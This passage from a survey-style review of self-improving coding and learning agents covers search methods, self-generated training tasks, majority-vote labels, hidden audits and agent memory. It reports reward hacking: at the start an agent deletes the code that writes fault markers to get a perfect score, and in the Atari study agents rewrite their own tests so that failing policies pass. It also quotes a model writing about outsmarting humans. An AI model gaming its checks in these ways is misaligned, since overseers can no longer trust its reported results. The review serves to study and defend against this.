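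One version of the agent quickly reached the maximum score of 2.0 by deleting the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The model then had no markers to copy, so the detector found nothing, but the fault was still there. Another version scored only 1.67 but had reduced the fault without deleting that code.

The researchers hid the detector's code from the agent while it edited itself, and they report that such gaming was more common when the code was visible. Hiding the code was not enough, because the detector relied on records that the agent's own code produced. A secure check must also collect its evidence independently of the agent.

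### Changing how the search works

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an earlier design, the Gödel Agent of 2024, which changes its own program while running. The agent reads its current code, tests its performance, replaces parts of the code in memory and then calls its improvement routine again. That routine is part of the code the agent can replace, so unlike the DGM, the agent can rewrite its own method of improvement.

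*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) presents SICA, which likewise uses one agent both to solve tasks and to edit its own code. Its score rose from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified. Much of the early gain came from faster file editing. The model struggled to come up with new ideas, and a poor early idea could affect the rest of a run. The increase shows that the final harness was better than the first, but without a control it doesn't measure how much self-editing contributed.

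The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), which first appeared in 2025, changes how the search chooses parents. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's own score poorly predicted how good its descendants would become, with a correlation of 0.285 in a DGM run on SWE-bench. The HGM instead pools the results of an agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves six of ten tasks and its two children solve four and five, so the family's success rate is 15/30, or 50%. Agent B solves only four, but its two children solve seven each, for a rate of 18/30, or 60%. The HGM would usually extend B's family, although A has the better score. This pooled rate had a correlation of 0.778 with later success.

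Wang and colleagues compared SICA, the DGM and the HGM from the same starting agent, which solved 24 of 60 SWE-bench tasks. Each system was allowed up to 800 task attempts, though SICA stopped early because of repeated errors. SICA's best agent solved 30 tasks, the DGM's 32 and the HGM's 34. The two-task difference between the HGM and the DGM is weak evidence that the HGM finds better agents. The difference in computing time is much clearer. The HGM used 517 processor-hours and the DGM 1,231, though part of this difference comes from the HGM running more steps in parallel.

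A longer HGM run on the full SWE-bench Verified produced an agent that Wang and colleagues then tested on SWE-bench Lite. The search had already used 93 of Lite's 300 tasks. On the other 207, the improved agent solved 83, the starting agent 72 and SWE-agent, a leading system designed by people, 82, all with the same model. The gain over the starting agent is good evidence of improvement on unseen tasks of a similar kind. The comparison with SWE-agent shows that the search roughly matched a hand-built design.

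Other agents have done less well at designing agents. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026) had coding agents build new agents for several benchmarks, and only five of 39 configurations beat the average of the human-built baselines. None fully surpassed the baseline on SWE-bench.

### Changing the evidence behind each edit

The DGM and HGM normally base an edit on one failed attempt, which may reflect a lasting weakness or an accident. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds two kinds of comparison. Its system, the MGM, can show the editor the same agent's attempts at two tasks, to reveal a recurring mistake. It can also show two agents' attempts at the same task. If one succeeded and the other failed, the failing agent looks for something in the successful approach that it can build into its own code.

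With 200 task attempts each, the HGM raised the number of solved SWE-bench tasks from 41 to 44 out of 60, and the MGM raised it to 47. On Polyglot, the HGM raised the score from 50.8% to 77.9%, and the MGM raised it to 93.2%. The Polyglot gap is large, but it comes from very few runs. Without the comparison between agents, the MGM reached only 74.6%, below the HGM, which makes neither kind of comparison. Either the two kinds of comparison work much better together or single runs vary a lot.

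The agents developed on Polyglot then attempted tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with larger projects. The HGM's agent scored 13.3%, below the starting agent's 16.7%, while the MGM's scored 26.7%. This supports the claim that comparisons produce more general edits, but this result also comes from a single search by each method.

Scores from different papers are a poor way to rank these systems. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists best SWE-bench results of 50.0% for the DGM, 56.7% for the HGM and 78.3% for the MGM. But the starting agents' scores also rose, from 20.0% to 40.0% to 68.3%, largely because the later experiments used stronger models. The gains shrank from 30 points to 16.7 and then 10, though they are only roughly comparable because the task sets differed and a strong starting agent has less room to improve.

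### Evolving without task scores

In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) removed benchmark scores from the self-improvement loop. Their method, ELITE, has the model read the current agent's code and propose seven improvements. The agent implements each one in a separate copy of itself. The model then compares the seven programs to find which changes work well together and which conflict, and writes a new version that combines the compatible ones. In one case, it combined a change that let the agent read a command's full output with one that reported whether the command had succeeded.

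The new version replaces the old one only if it passes basic checks, for instance that it compiles and can still call its tools. After the search, the researchers tested the resulting agents on three benchmarks. The DGM and HGM had used the same 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their searches. All the agents used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Method | SWE-bench Pro (60 tasks) | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
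|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| ELITE variant that keeps the highest-scoring copy | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| ELITE without the basic checks | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.3% |

ELITE's score on SWE-bench Pro is slightly lower than those of the DGM and HGM but more impressive, because they had practised on the test tasks and ELITE had never used them. The DGM gained almost 27 points on those tasks and nothing on the other two benchmarks. In its only run, the variant that chose copies by their SWE-bench Pro scores had the best result on that benchmark but scored below the starting agent on Polyglot.

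The pattern was weaker with another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus. The DGM and HGM each gained six points on SWE-bench Verified, and the HGM gained eight on Polyglot. ELITE gained 8.7 points on SWE-bench Verified and 11.3 on Polyglot. The HGM's success on SWE-bench Lite shows that score-guided search can produce improvements that carry over, at least to similar tasks. People who designed a rival method ran these comparisons, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

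ELITE still depends on its basic checks, and without them the agents ended up worse than the one they started from. The checks establish that a new version works as a program, but not that it is better. In one run, performance fell after two of the five accepted changes, and the drops showed up only in benchmark tests afterwards.

Some methods that use scores guide the search with one set of tasks and judge the result with another. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a system that evolves on ten Polyglot exercises and then tests its better agents on fifty unseen ones. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* mentions another system, AIDE², which keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation.

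### Why passing the tests is weaker than being correct

By late 2025, the best agents solved more than 70% of SWE-bench Verified. *The End of Code Review* (2026) cites such scores as the most direct evidence that coding agents can replace human reviewers. That argument holds only if passing the tests means roughly the same thing as a reviewer's approval, which may not be true for several reasons.

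Tests cover only some of the ways a program can fail. The faulty lookup function described earlier passed all four of its tests but still returned the wrong item at position −1. Human reviewers removed unsolvable tasks from SWE-bench Verified, but a wrong patch can still pass a solvable task's tests. Self-improvement makes this problem more serious, because a loop that rewards passing tests will also reward habits that exploit gaps in those tests.

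The tests can also leak into the search. When o1 diagnosed a failed task, the DGM gave it the hidden tests and their results. Zhang and colleagues instructed o1 to propose only general improvements and found no hard-coded answers when they inspected the edits. The MGM experiments avoided this risk by keeping the tests and their results from the agents throughout the search.

Solutions may also leak, because SWE-bench issues come from public projects whose real fixes are online, where a model may have seen them in training. Zhang and colleagues considered this likely and chose Polyglot partly because models were less likely to have trained on it. The model's weights stay fixed during these searches, so memorised fixes would raise the scores of both the first and last agents and would not by themselves create a gain. However, a new harness could score better by helping the model recall a known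 fix, for example through repeated attempts.

Overlap between benchmarks is easier to test for. The HGM's improved agent solved 11 more tasks than the starting agent among the 207 unseen tasks in SWE-bench Lite, and four more among the 93 it had practised on. The gain was slightly larger on the unseen tasks (5.3 percentage points against 4.3), so there is no sign that the agent had merely adapted to the practised ones. Tasks from both groups could still have leaked into the model's training data, so Wang and colleagues also tested the agent on SWE-bench-Live, which has more recent tasks. It solved 27.0%, compared with 24.7% for the previous best on the leaderboard.

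A patch can also pass every test even though the project's maintainers would refuse it. Suppose a program crashes on badly formatted dates. An agent could catch the error and return today's date. If the tests check only that the program no longer crashes, the patch passes, but it hides bad data from users. Other patches duplicate existing code or make a later change harder. The scores for the DGM, HGM, MGM and ELITE all count passed tests, without a maintainer's opinion, so they don't show how much of the new work a project would accept.

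### What a proof checker certifies

Formal proof removes the problem of untested inputs. The user states a claim in a formal language and supplies a proof. A program called a proof checker then checks that every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. For the lookup function, the claim could be that it returns the default value for every position outside the list. No valid proof exists for the faulty version, because the claim is false at position −1.

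The checker certifies only the claim as written. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts lists and asks for a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that condition. They also have to ask for proof that the output contains the same items as the input. Misreadings can be subtler in mathematics. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0 is a theorem. Someone has to check that the formal statement matches the intended claim.

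Wang and colleagues proved that perfect knowledge of each agent family's prospects would be enough to reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions, assuming that finding proofs uses none of the budget and that every edit uses the same amount of it. HGM has only an estimate of those prospects, and the theorem doesn't establish that the estimate is good enough.

Liu and colleagues similarly proved that comparing attempts makes a successful fix more likely, provided the comparisons correctly narrow down the possible causes. Their simulations assume the same advantage, and without it the MGM does no better than the HGM. Experiments are needed to test whether a language model actually diagnoses faults better by comparing attempts.

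A checked proof, like a correct patch, does not establish that the agent that found it has improved. If an agent fails to prove a theorem but succeeds after many changes to its instructions, the cause may be the new instructions, a longer search or luck. To find out which, researchers would have to test the old and new versions on the same unseen theorems with the same computing budget, and repeat the attempts.

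The Gödel machine, by contrast, has to prove a theorem about its own improvement. In *Goedel Machines*, Schmidhuber argues that rewrites justified by such a proof are globally optimal, within the limits of what a formal system can prove. But the proof needs axioms describing how the machine behaves in its environment. Zhang and colleagues point out that a testing tool that helps an agent in one set-up may confuse it in another, depending on the model's training and the task. Nobody has axioms that would predict this for a language model, so researchers have to run the agent to find out.

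## Agents that write their own tasks, answers and tests

The self-rewriting coding agents changed their own code, but people had collected the tasks and written the tests used to score the agents. Good tasks with reliable answers take a lot of human work to produce, so researchers have tried letting models supply them. In some systems the model writes only the tasks, while in others it also supplies the answer key, its own training data or the tests used to decide which version to keep. Each of these saves work but removes a chance for an outsider to catch a mistake.

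### Tasks from the agent, answers from a program

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on programming puzzles that the model wrote itself. Each puzzle consists of a short program, an input and the program's output for that input. The model writes the program and the input, and Python runs the program on the input to find the output. The training software discards a puzzle if the program crashes, uses a banned package or gives different outputs in two runs.

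The model then has to work out one part from the others. Suppose a program adds up the even numbers in a list, so the input [3, 4, 8] gives the output 12. In one kind of task, the model is given the program and the input and must predict the output. In another, it is given the program and the output and must find an input that produces 12. Any such input counts, including [12], because Python checks the answer by running the program. In the third, the model is given several inputs and outputs with a short description and must write the program, which Python then tests on pairs the model has not seen.

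The same model earns rewards for solving puzzles and for writing useful ones. A correct solution earns 1. Writing a puzzle earns 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts in which the model solves it, but a puzzle that it always or never solves earns nothing. For example, writing a puzzle that it solves in one of eight attempts earns 0.875, while writing one that it solves in seven of eight earns 0.125. This pushes the model towards writing puzzles that it can only just solve.

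Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on standard maths and programming benchmarks that they had not used in training. The average score of a coding model with seven billion parameters rose from 40.2 to 50.4, while the best comparable model trained on human-collected problems scored 48.6. The general-purpose model of the same size rose from 39.8 to about 46.8, and the version its developer had trained to follow instructions scored 46.7. As with SPIRAL, some of the gain may therefore come from abilities that ordinary later training would also bring out, although here the model needed no human-written problems. Llama-3.1-8B rose only from 16.0 to 19.2, while training on human-collected maths problems raised it to 20.5.

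Python checks only the answers, not the reasoning behind them. Zhao and colleagues found that the Llama model occasionally wrote worrying passages. In their self-play survey, Yu and colleagues quote one about outsmarting "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

Running a program can check an answer to a puzzle about that program, but a task such as exchanging a customer's order has no such ready-made check. *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025) therefore has the agent write a checking program for every task. The agent first uses its tools to explore its surroundings, such as a simulated shop. It then writes an instruction, a program that checks the result, an example solution and three examples of failure. The training software keeps the task only if the checking program accepts the solution and rejects all three failures.

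Only 5.2% of the tasks passed this filter. To see what each part contributed, one of the researchers inspected 50 attempts by hand for each version of the filter. Requiring a working solution removed many impossible tasks but favoured lenient checking programs, some of which accepted an agent that had done nothing. Also requiring the three failures removed these false acceptances from the sample, but with only 50 attempts, a 5% false-acceptance rate would have had about an 8% chance of going unnoticed. Many of the remaining tasks were still impossible, often because the instruction left something out, such as which order the customer wanted to return.

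Llama-3.1-8B then trained on its own successful attempts at 800 such tasks. Its average success rate on existing benchmark tasks rose from 12.0% to 23.5%. Web browsing rose from 16.2% to 44.9%, which accounted for more than 60% of the average gain. Calculation tasks rose from 20.3% to 31.8%, retail service from 8.9% to 13.0% and airline service from 2.5% to 4.2%. An earlier method, in which the model wrote tasks without exploring first and judged the attempts itself, averaged 12.9%.

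The number of different tasks mattered as well as their quality. In the calculation setting, training on more attempts at the same 200 tasks raised the success rate on those tasks but slightly lowered it on the benchmark. With 800 tasks, extra attempts improved both. Zhou and colleagues also found that the agent mostly learned skills specific to each setting rather than becoming better at using tools in general.

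### A majority vote in place of the answer key

A maths problem in ordinary words comes with no program to run for the answer, so *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a majority vote. It starts with two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes problems and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each problem ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label that training treats as correct.

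If a share p of the Solver's answers match the label, the Challenger earns 1 − 2|p − ½|, minus a penalty for problems that resemble others in the batch. This reward is highest when half of the answers match. The trained Challenger then writes 8,000 problems, and the training software keeps those with three to seven matching answers out of ten. The Solver trains on these problems to produce the label, and the cycle repeats.

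The vote gives the wrong label when the Solver keeps making the same mistake. Suppose the correct answer is 12, but the Solver answers 18 six times and 12 four times. The label is then 18, and the problem stays in the training set because six matching answers is within the permitted range. If the answers in training split the same way, the average reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Under the group-average method used for games, each wrong answer gets a credit of (1 − 0.6)/0.49, or about +0.8, and each right answer gets (0 − 0.6)/0.49, about −1.2.

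Training therefore makes the Solver more likely to answer 18. If the probability of that answer rises from 60% to 70%, the chance that it gets at least six of the next ten votes rises from 63% to 85%. The Solver's answers then match its own label more often, but its accuracy on the problem falls from 40% to 30%.

Voting can still raise the overall score. Suppose the Solver is right 60% of the time on 70 of 100 problems. On each of the other 30, it is right 40% of the time and otherwise gives the same wrong answer. Its accuracy is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54%. If training continues until the Solver always gives its majority answer, accuracy rises to 70% and stops there. But its coverage, the set of tasks it can solve at least some of the time, shrinks from all 100 problems to 70.

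In R-Zero's own results, the average maths score of Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 42.6 to 49.1 in three rounds, then fell to 46.5 in the fourth. When an untrained Challenger wrote the problems, the score reached only 45.0, so the Challenger's training contributed more than half of the three-round gain.

Huang and colleagues estimated how many labels were right by using GPT-4o as an answer key. The share of correct labels fell from 79% in the first round to 69% and then 63%, as the problems became harder. With Gemini as the key and a different sample, it fell from 71% to 49% by the third round and 42% by the fourth. Neither model is a perfect key, so the exact accuracy is uncertain, but both estimates fell in every round. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar decline for VisPlay, a system that writes its own questions about images. Its estimated label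 accuracy fell from 72% to 61% over three rounds.

Wrong labels do not fully explain the decline in R-Zero's scores. The smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) started getting worse when about 71% of its labels were right, while the four-billion-parameter model kept improving until only about half were right. Huang and colleagues suggest that training only on a model's own output also reduces its variety and strengthens its biases. When one model played both Challenger and Solver, its score peaked after the first round, and only 33% of its labels were right by the third round.

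*Easy Samples Are All You Need* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more cautious method, which starts with 2,000 easy problems with known answers and gradually adds harder problems without them. If all of the model's answers to a problem agree, that answer becomes the label. If they nearly agree, the model reviews them and chooses one. The remaining problems wait for a later round. The average maths score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 32.6 before training to 37.1 after one round and 40.3 after three.

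The self-play survey by Yu and colleagues later reported that gains from this method had levelled off. A larger model's score had risen from 45.3 to 50.6 by the third round, but further rounds improved both models little or made them worse. These figures are uncertain because they rely on small benchmarks. About three-fifths of the smaller model's gain between the first and third rounds came from one maths competition, on which it went from one correct answer out of 30 to four.

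The survey attributes the plateau to errors accumulating in the labels, but running out of new problems could also cause one. *RemoteZero* (2026) describes a model that learns without labels to find places in images of the Earth's surface. Its test accuracy rose from 63.2% after the first round to 71.3% after the sixth, but the gains were levelling off by then. Accuracy continued to rise when the researchers kept doubling the amount of data.

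Voting also requires answers that can match, and two essays are almost never identical. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that R-Zero is hard to apply to creative writing or dialogue. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a third role, a judge, to cover such tasks.

### Training data from the model, questions from people

In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), a model writes its own training data but is tested on human-written questions. The model reads a passage and lists facts and implications that follow from it. The training software fine-tunes a copy of the model on this list, then asks the copy questions about the passage without showing it the text. The model writes several lists for each passage, and the software trains it to write lists like the one whose copy answers best.

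Before any update, Qwen2.5-7B answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage alone gave 33.5%, and adding the model's own list gave 39.7%. Two rounds of reinforcement raised this to 47.0%, slightly better than the 46.3% from lists by GPT-4.1. Reinforcement helped less when the model learned 200 passages together. Lists from the original model gave 41.0% and lists from the reinforced model gave 43.8%, so most of the improvement came from having a list.

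People wrote the questions and answers, so a list full of errors would earn little reward. But the method needs such questions for every passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write them too, which would let it train on any text. A model that misread a passage might then write a wrong list and a test with the same wrong answers.

Another experiment used abstract puzzles in which the model had to infer a rule from a few examples. The model chose how to vary the examples and which training settings to use. Reinforcement learning raised the share of successful updates from 20% to 72.5%, but the test had only eight puzzles. Zweiger and colleagues had picked puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings.

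Weight updates can also interfere with one another. As the model learned more passages one at a time, it gradually got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), which builds on this work, points out that a self-written update could in principle be any code, including a change to the harness. Both papers, however, limit it to training data and settings.

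Other systems train on their own reasoning, an approach known as bootstrapping. A model writes several chains of reasoning for a problem and trains on those that lead to an accepted answer. The survey *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) cites SiriuS, a 2025 system that bootstraps reasoning in groups of agents. Bootstrapping can train a model on faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck. In a group, a correct final answer also doesn't show which agents contributed to it.

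In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (2026), one model serves as agent, optimiser and evaluator. According to the paper, such a loop may reinforce its own errors. To counter this, the method trains the model on what a team of its copies achieves together. This can correct a mistake only if at least some of the copies avoid it.

### Tests that the agent can rewrite

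*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* describes what happens when an agent controls both its code and the tests for it. The agents play Atari games by writing a program, called a policy, that chooses each move. Each agent starts with a weak policy and a few tests, and it can rewrite both in each of ten rounds. It sees the current code, the test results and whether the system accepted its previous version. Its self-score, from 0 to 1, is usually the share of its own tests that the policy passes.

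Guo and colleagues measured deployment performance separately by having the final policy play 30 games, six for each of five hidden random seeds. These games behaved slightly differently from the ones the agent had seen, for instance by sometimes repeating the previous action. The agent never saw these games or their scores.

Seven models each worked on five games and could change their tests without restriction. All 35 final self-scores were at least 0.70, yet 15 of the policies scored below random play in deployment. Six of those were in *Pong*, where a policy can score at most 0.3 points below random play, but others were clear failures. On *Seaquest*, GPT-5.5 ended with a self-score of 1.00 and a deployment score of zero, compared with 68 for random play.

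Some agents never found a good policy, and others found one but later overwrote it. In one run of *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball to break bricks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2. Throughout the run, its policy passed nearly all of the tests the model had written.

An agent can give itself a score of 1.00 without cheating. A test might check only that the paddle moves towards the ball, and even careful tests could miss a weakness that appears only under the altered conditions. In either case, the score is a poor basis for deciding which version to keep. The agents in S³Gym also misjudged their own play, but they could not change how they were scored.

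### A hidden audit

The remedy that Guo and colleagues propose leaves the agent's tests in place but no longer lets them decide which version to keep. Software outside the agent's control runs the current policy and the new one on a fixed set of hidden games, separate from the final evaluation. If the current policy averages b and the new one averages c, the system accepts the new one when

c ≥ b − δ,

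where the allowance δ is a set share of |b| or a fixed minimum, whichever is larger. With a share of 10% and a small minimum, a current score of 14 gives an allowance of 1.4, so the new policy needs at least 12.6. A rejection restores both the old policy and the old tests. The agent learns only whether the system accepted its version. The paper calls this method SEAL, the same acronym that Zweiger and colleagues use for their unrelated method, so "the hidden audit" is a clearer name.

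The table compares the hidden audit with five other rules on *Breakout*. Each figure is the average deployment score over three runs, plus or minus half the difference between the best and worst runs.

| Rule for accepting a new version | GPT-5.5 | Gemini-3-Flash | Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 19.1 ± 17.9 |
| The agent may only make its tests stricter | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 8.4 ± 1.4 | 9.3 ± 2.1 |
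| The policy must beat a trivial baseline in a check the agent writes | 5.4 ± 3.1 | 8.1 ± 1.4 | 8.5 ± 6.1 |
| The agent's own tests decide, and a rejection restores the old version | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 7.6 ± 3.4 |
| An outside audit decides, but the agent sees its scores | 8.3 ± 1.3 | 28.0 ± 1.4 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
| Hidden audit | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 35.1 ± 26.0 |

GPT-5.5 averaged 7.4 in deployment with no restriction and 15.2 with the hidden audit. Its self-score was 1.00 in both cases, so the self-score did not reflect the difference. Neither stricter tests, which can still test the wrong things, nor the trivial baseline helped reliably. For four of the six models that Guo and colleagues compared this way, both rules gave worse results than no restriction.

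Scores varied widely between runs, with Doubao's best and worst audited runs 52 points apart. For GPT-5.5, the reported averages and ranges imply that the worst audited run scored at most about 10 and the best unrestricted run at least about 10, so the two sets of runs meet or overlap. It is more certain that the audit raised scores than by how much, because the audited average was higher for all six models. If the audit made no difference, that would happen in about one in 64 experiments.

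Revealing the audit scores gave the agent a new target to optimise. Hiding them worked better for five of the six models and equally well for the sixth, though for several models the difference was small compared with the spread.

These comparisons did not give every rule the same number of proposed versions. When Guo and colleagues equalised that number for four models, the average final score was 7.7 with no restriction, 13.9 when the agent's own tests determined which versions were kept, and 15.4 with the hidden audit. Peak scores were similar under all three rules, but the unrestricted agents then lost an average of 6.9 points, compared with 0.5 with the agent's own tests and 0.4 with the audit. Most of the benefit came from keeping a good version once the agent had found it, and the agent's own tests did this almost as well as the audit. This weakens the paper's conclusion that reliable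 self-improvement needs an outside check. The results also varied a lot between experiments, with GPT-5.5 scoring 19.9 under its own tests here but only 7.2 in the table.

The hidden audit also raised the average final score in nine of 12 comparisons across four models and three other games. It made no difference in two and lowered the score slightly in one. GPT-5.5's score rose from 272 to 640 on *Space Invaders* and from −21 to −6 on *Pong*.

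### The limits of the agent's own evidence

Guo and colleagues also give a mathematical limit for any acceptance rule that relies only on evidence the agent can see. Such a rule can reject a harmless update, with probability α, or accept a harmful one, with probability β. Let P₊ be the distribution of the visible evidence after harmless updates and P₋ its distribution after harmful ones. The total variation distance, TV(P₊, P₋), is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the evidence looks the same in both cases and 1 if it always distinguishes them. The limit is

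α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋).

To see why, let A be the set of evidence for which the rule accepts an update. Then α = 1 − P₊(A) and β = P₋(A), so α + β = 1 − [P₊(A) − P₋(A)]. By definition, the difference in brackets is at most the total variation distance.

Suppose all of an agent's tests pass after 90% of harmless updates and 70% of harmful ones, and the rule uses no other evidence. The distance is 0.2, so the two error rates must add up to at least 0.8. Accepting an update whenever all the tests pass reaches this minimum, because it rejects 10% of harmless updates (α = 0.1) and accepts 70% of harmful ones (β = 0.7). No such rule can bring both error rates below 0.4, and tossing a coin would make each 0.5.

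The inequality does not give the size of the distance in practice. The comparison with equal numbers of proposals suggests that the agents' own tests were quite informative about *Breakout*. Where such tests provide little information, the rule needs better outside evidence. For example, an audit that passed 95% of harmless updates and 20% of harmful ones would have error rates of 5% and 20%, which add up to only 0.25.

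An audit score is still a proxy, because the audit's games are only a sample and may not match deployment. In a longer run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the hidden audit accepted two early versions and rejected all 19 that followed. The second accepted version raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2, but deployment performance fell from 17.6 to 13.8.

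## Tools, memory and users: improvement in settings that respond to the agent

A hidden audit can replay the same games after every update, but a deployed agent gets a stream of new tasks, often from people who return with corrections and changed plans. Most such agents learn through context updates, mainly by keeping notes. Whether the notes help depends on how the agent writes them and whether the people and programs around it still behave as they did when it wrote them.

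### From an episode to a stored lesson

Most memory systems repeat four steps. The agent records an episode, judges whether it succeeded, draws a lesson from it and retrieves the lesson when a similar task comes up. In *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026), for example, if a program rejects the agent's output because a field has the wrong format, the agent stores a rule to recheck field formats. The rule is ordinary text, so other agents can use it too.

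*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory system for agents that use websites and repair software. Each stored lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and some advice. When a task arrives, the system finds the most similar earlier tasks and adds their lessons to the agent's instructions. After the attempt, a judge model reads the record and labels it a success or a failure, without an answer key. The agent then writes down strategies from successes and warnings from failures, and the system adds these to the store without rewriting the old lessons.

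On about 680 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, this memory raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8%, of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 46.7% to 53.9% and of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 41.7% to 46.3%. The two Gemini models also gained 4.6 and 3.4 points on SWE-bench Verified. Evidence that lessons carry over between websites is more limited. Ouyang and colleagues highlight a gain on tasks that span several sites, but they tested only 29 such tasks, and the three models solved one, two and one additional tasks, respectively, with memory.

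The judge model correctly labeled 72.7% of the shopping tasks. To test how much its mistakes mattered, Ouyang and colleagues replaced its labels with the correct ones and then flipped a set share of them. The agent did about equally well when 70% to 90% of the labels were correct, and best when all were. A wrong label may do limited harm because the record still contains accurate details about how the website works. Lessons from failures raised the success rate on the shopping tasks from 46.5% to 49.7%.

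*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same model in three roles. A generator attempts the task, a reflector looks for lessons in the record of the attempt, and a curator turns them into short entries for a playbook. Each entry has counts of how often it helped or misled the generator. Ordinary code adds the new entries and removes near-duplicates, so the model never rewrites the whole playbook.

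The method, ACE, avoids a failure its designers call context collapse. An earlier system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, had the model rewrite all its notes after every task. In one run, the agent's accuracy was 66.7% when its notes reached 18,282 tokens. At the next step, the model cut them to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% of an agent with no notes.

ACE can build its playbook with or without the correct answers to the practice tasks. The table compares the two approaches on separate test tasks, using DeepSeek-V3.1.

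| Benchmark | No playbook | Playbook built with correct answers | Playbook built without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (operating simulated apps), average score | 42.4 | 59.4 | 57.2 |
| FiNER (labelling terms in financial reports) | 70.7 | 78.3 | 71.1 |
| Formula (financial calculations) | 67.5 | 85.5 | 83.0 |

In AppWorld the agent writes code to operate apps such as email, and it can see when the code fails, so it gets useful feedback even without the correct answers. In FiNER the agent chooses one of 139 labels, and a wrong label causes no visible error. Without the correct answers, almost all of the gain on FiNER disappeared. When the agent also built its playbook during the test instead of beforehand, its accuracy fell to 67.3%, lower than with no playbook. Policy discussions, such as those that feed the memory of Bailey's Dialectica, provide neither correct answers nor error messages.

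### When stored experience does harm

Correct feedback does not guarantee a useful memory. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 abstract puzzles that it could already solve without help. When the model rewrote its stored lessons after each puzzle, it solved only about half the puzzles by the tenth pass through the set. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds of refreshing the lessons.

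A larger experiment used 33 puzzles that the model had solved without memory, and repeated the test ten times. The average success rate was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass and 38.5% after ten. Without memory, the model solved all 33 puzzles at least once in ten tries, compared with 22 after one pass and 20 after ten. But the figure of 33 was guaranteed because the researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve, and a fresh set of ten tries might have missed a few. This selection does not explain the drop in average success between the first and tenth passes.

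Zhang and colleagues identify three causes. The model sometimes drew a single lesson from puzzles that had little in common. It left out the conditions under which a lesson applied, so advice for one kind of task interfered with another. And when many similar tasks came in a row, the lessons fitted those tasks too closely.

The order and grouping of tasks affect what an agent learns. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, success rates were 17 to 38 points lower when a model updated its lessons batch by batch than when it wrote them from the same records in one pass. Batches that mixed different kinds of chore lowered success rates more than batches of one kind. *S³Gym* also cites a 2026 analysis in which memory-based agents varied widely between runs and were very sensitive to task order. A gain measured in one order may not appear in another, so testers need to shuffle the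 tasks and repeat the run.

Newer models have the same problem when they manage their own notes. Zhang and colleagues gave four of them full control over a memory for 400 steps. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% and finished at 68%. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% without memory to 40%, then fell to 18%, and GLM 5.2 rose from 22% to 44%, then fell back to 22%. Claude Sonnet 5 peaked at 58% and finished at 48%, still above the 40% it scored without memory. Measuring from the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates these declines, but two of the four models finished ten points below their scores without memory.

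An agent can instead keep the episodes themselves. On AppWorld, Qwen3.5-27B completed 66% of tasks without memory and 73% with condensed records of all its past attempts in the prompt. With an ACE playbook, it completed 76% when the playbook was built using correct answers and 65% when it was built without them. For GPT-5-mini, the records raised the completion rate from 14% to 23%, while ACE with correct answers lowered it to 10%. ACE's benefit therefore depends on the model as well as the feedback. Keeping every record works only temporarily, because the collection keeps growing and the agent eventually has to summarise or discard some of it.

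Many agents also use skills, which are files of instructions for a type of task, often with examples and checklists. In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) kept the model, task and tests the same and searched for tasks that an agent failed with one skill but solved with a different skill or none. They confirmed 125 such failures. In another 182 cases, the agent succeeded but used more tokens and time than in the comparison run, and at least one of the two more than doubled.

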